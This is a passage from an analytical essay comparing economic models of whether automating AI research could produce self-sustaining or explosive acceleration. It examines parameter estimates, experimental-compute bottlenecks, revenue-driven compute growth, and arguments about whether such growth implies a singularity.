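| Share of that growth due to algorithms | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Exponent for task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
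| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Both central estimates meet their conditions, but the ranges are wide. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs. The efficiency return exceeded 1 for 56 per cent of them, the capability return for 85 per cent and both for 49 per cent. He says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too weak to support a precise probability.

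The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true growth of inference efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. Both conditions held in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

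The capability return also has weaknesses. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the estimate provides little direct evidence about research projects that last weeks. Including tasks down to one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead, so that no task can make up for another, has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but together they reduce it to about 0.5.

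METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR rated their messiness on a scale from 0 to 16, and the average was 3.2. If AI improves more slowly at messy research than at these tasks, the human-only share shrinks more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

### Adding experimental compute

Tadepalli's model has no experimental compute, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His efficiency return treats the growth of research staff as the growth of all research inputs. But developers were also buying many more chips for experiments, which presumably contributed to the progress. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's total research inputs, including experimental compute, grew at about 1.15 a year, compared with the 0.86 that Tadepalli uses. With the higher figure, the efficiency return falls to 0.92/1.15 = 0.80, which fails its condition, while the capability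 return falls to about 2.6, which still meets its own. Tadepalli includes 1.15 only as the top of his range, because experimental compute isn't the kind of compute in his model.

Even a return of 0.80 may be too optimistic for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. A return above 1 is enough for research to sustain itself only if AI labour can eventually replace experiments. If experiments keep a weight of two thirds, the return must exceed 3, as in Whitfill and Wu's case where the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1.

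Other choices of data change the result in the opposite direction. Staff numbers at frontier developers have more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by about 23 per cent a year. If developers learn from one another's work, the wider group may be the relevant one, and using it would give an efficiency return of about 4.4.

Tadepalli also acknowledges that his growth rates come from different periods. He measures research staff mostly since late 2022, but his main source for inference efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. That source tracks models anyone can download, often from companies whose staff he doesn't count, so the ratio compares progress at one group of companies with research effort at another.

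Both calibrations assume steady growth. Algorithms take time to respond when research inputs start growing faster, so dividing the growth of A by the growth of inputs soon after a speed-up understates the return. This error is plausible because staff numbers jumped after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues think the steady past is a reasonable guide but note that the method would stop working if growth began to accelerate.

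### What each model assumes about allocation

Tadepalli's conditions rely on developers assigning people and AI to tasks in the best way. Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't, because it depends only on how research responds to better AI. They assume cost minimisation only when they estimate the condition's terms from spending shares.

In Tadepalli's model, a developer that always wasted a fifth of its potential research would progress more slowly at any given A, but the two conditions that determine whether progress accelerates in the long run would not change. Failing to move people out of automated work is more serious. If researchers stayed spread evenly over all tasks, the ceiling on research output would rise more slowly, and the capability return would be σ times its usual value. With the central inputs, it would fall from 3.45 to about 2.1. If σ were 0.3 instead, it would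 fall from 1.9 to 0.6, so poor assignment alone could prevent an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 is less sensitive to how well developers allocate their budgets. They assume that researchers and experimental compute both grew about threefold a year, so the relative weight of these two inputs hardly affects the result, and only the weight on fast-growing research inference matters much.

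Neither calibration includes the developer's choice of how to divide compute between research and customers. Better AI may lead a profit-maximising developer to move chips from sales to research, which would speed up progress without any new chips. But a developer that already uses half of its compute for research can at most double its research compute this way. While the shift lasted, an outsider could easily mistake the faster progress for a self-sustaining acceleration.

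### When revenue buys more compute

Better AI also brings in revenue, which a developer can spend on more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study this loop in a model of the whole economy. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes faster than exponential, which they call explosive, when these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

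In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Automating a task in computer hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields.

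These low thresholds depend on a Cobb–Douglas function for combining tasks, which rules out the bottlenecks in Tadepalli's model. With bottlenecks, extra AI workers would soon add little, unless AI took over new tasks fast enough to compensate. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth.

Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that can also describe a single developer. The strength of the research loop, 0.56 in their central case, is added to the strength of two loops that run through revenue. One pays for larger training runs and the other for more research compute. They haven't estimated the total, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose each point on the capabilities index raises revenue by y, compute spending rises in proportion to revenue, and compute has a weight of two thirds in research.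 Leaving out data, which revenue can also buy, the condition is

0.56 + 6.5·y + 6.5·(2/3)·y > 1

The combined loop can sustain itself if y, the revenue growth caused by each one-point improvement in models, is above about 4 per cent. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and a date no later than July 2026, or at least 11 points a year, so revenue grew by no more than about 10 per cent per point. If better models caused even half of that growth, the loop would be strong enough.

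That result is fragile, though, because investors still finance most of developers' spending, so compute doesn't simply follow revenue. More money also buys proportionally more compute only if chip prices don't rise, and H100 rents rose sharply in early 2026. The loop is also slow, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once. Over a few months, the assumption of fixed compute is therefore more realistic.

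### Faster growth without a singularity

Most of these models measure progress by how much AI labour a chip supplies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the standard version, including the one by Davidson and colleagues, describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this version as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also use research to make its AI systems smarter.

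Tadepalli's model has a similar gap, because it counts superhuman research judgement only as an efficiency gain on one task. Such judgement could accelerate progress even when his conditions fail. Cunningham and colleagues' condition could include this effect, since C covers every way better AI raises research output. But their 9 per cent comes from AI whose judgement is not yet clearly superhuman, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

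Ord's other objection is that in Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result follows from the choice of equation. If A grows at a rate proportional to A·ln(A), it can go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million in equal periods of time. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite at every date.

He also points out that each round of the loop takes time, because a developer has to find an improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work. A singularity is impossible unless this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the earlier example with a return of 1.25, the eleventh doubling of A takes exactly three months. When it begins, nearly six years have passed and A is about 1,000 times its starting level.

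Three months is also about how long a large training run takes today. For later doublings to be much quicker, developers would have to shorten those runs or keep improving a model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but say it is unclear how far either could go.
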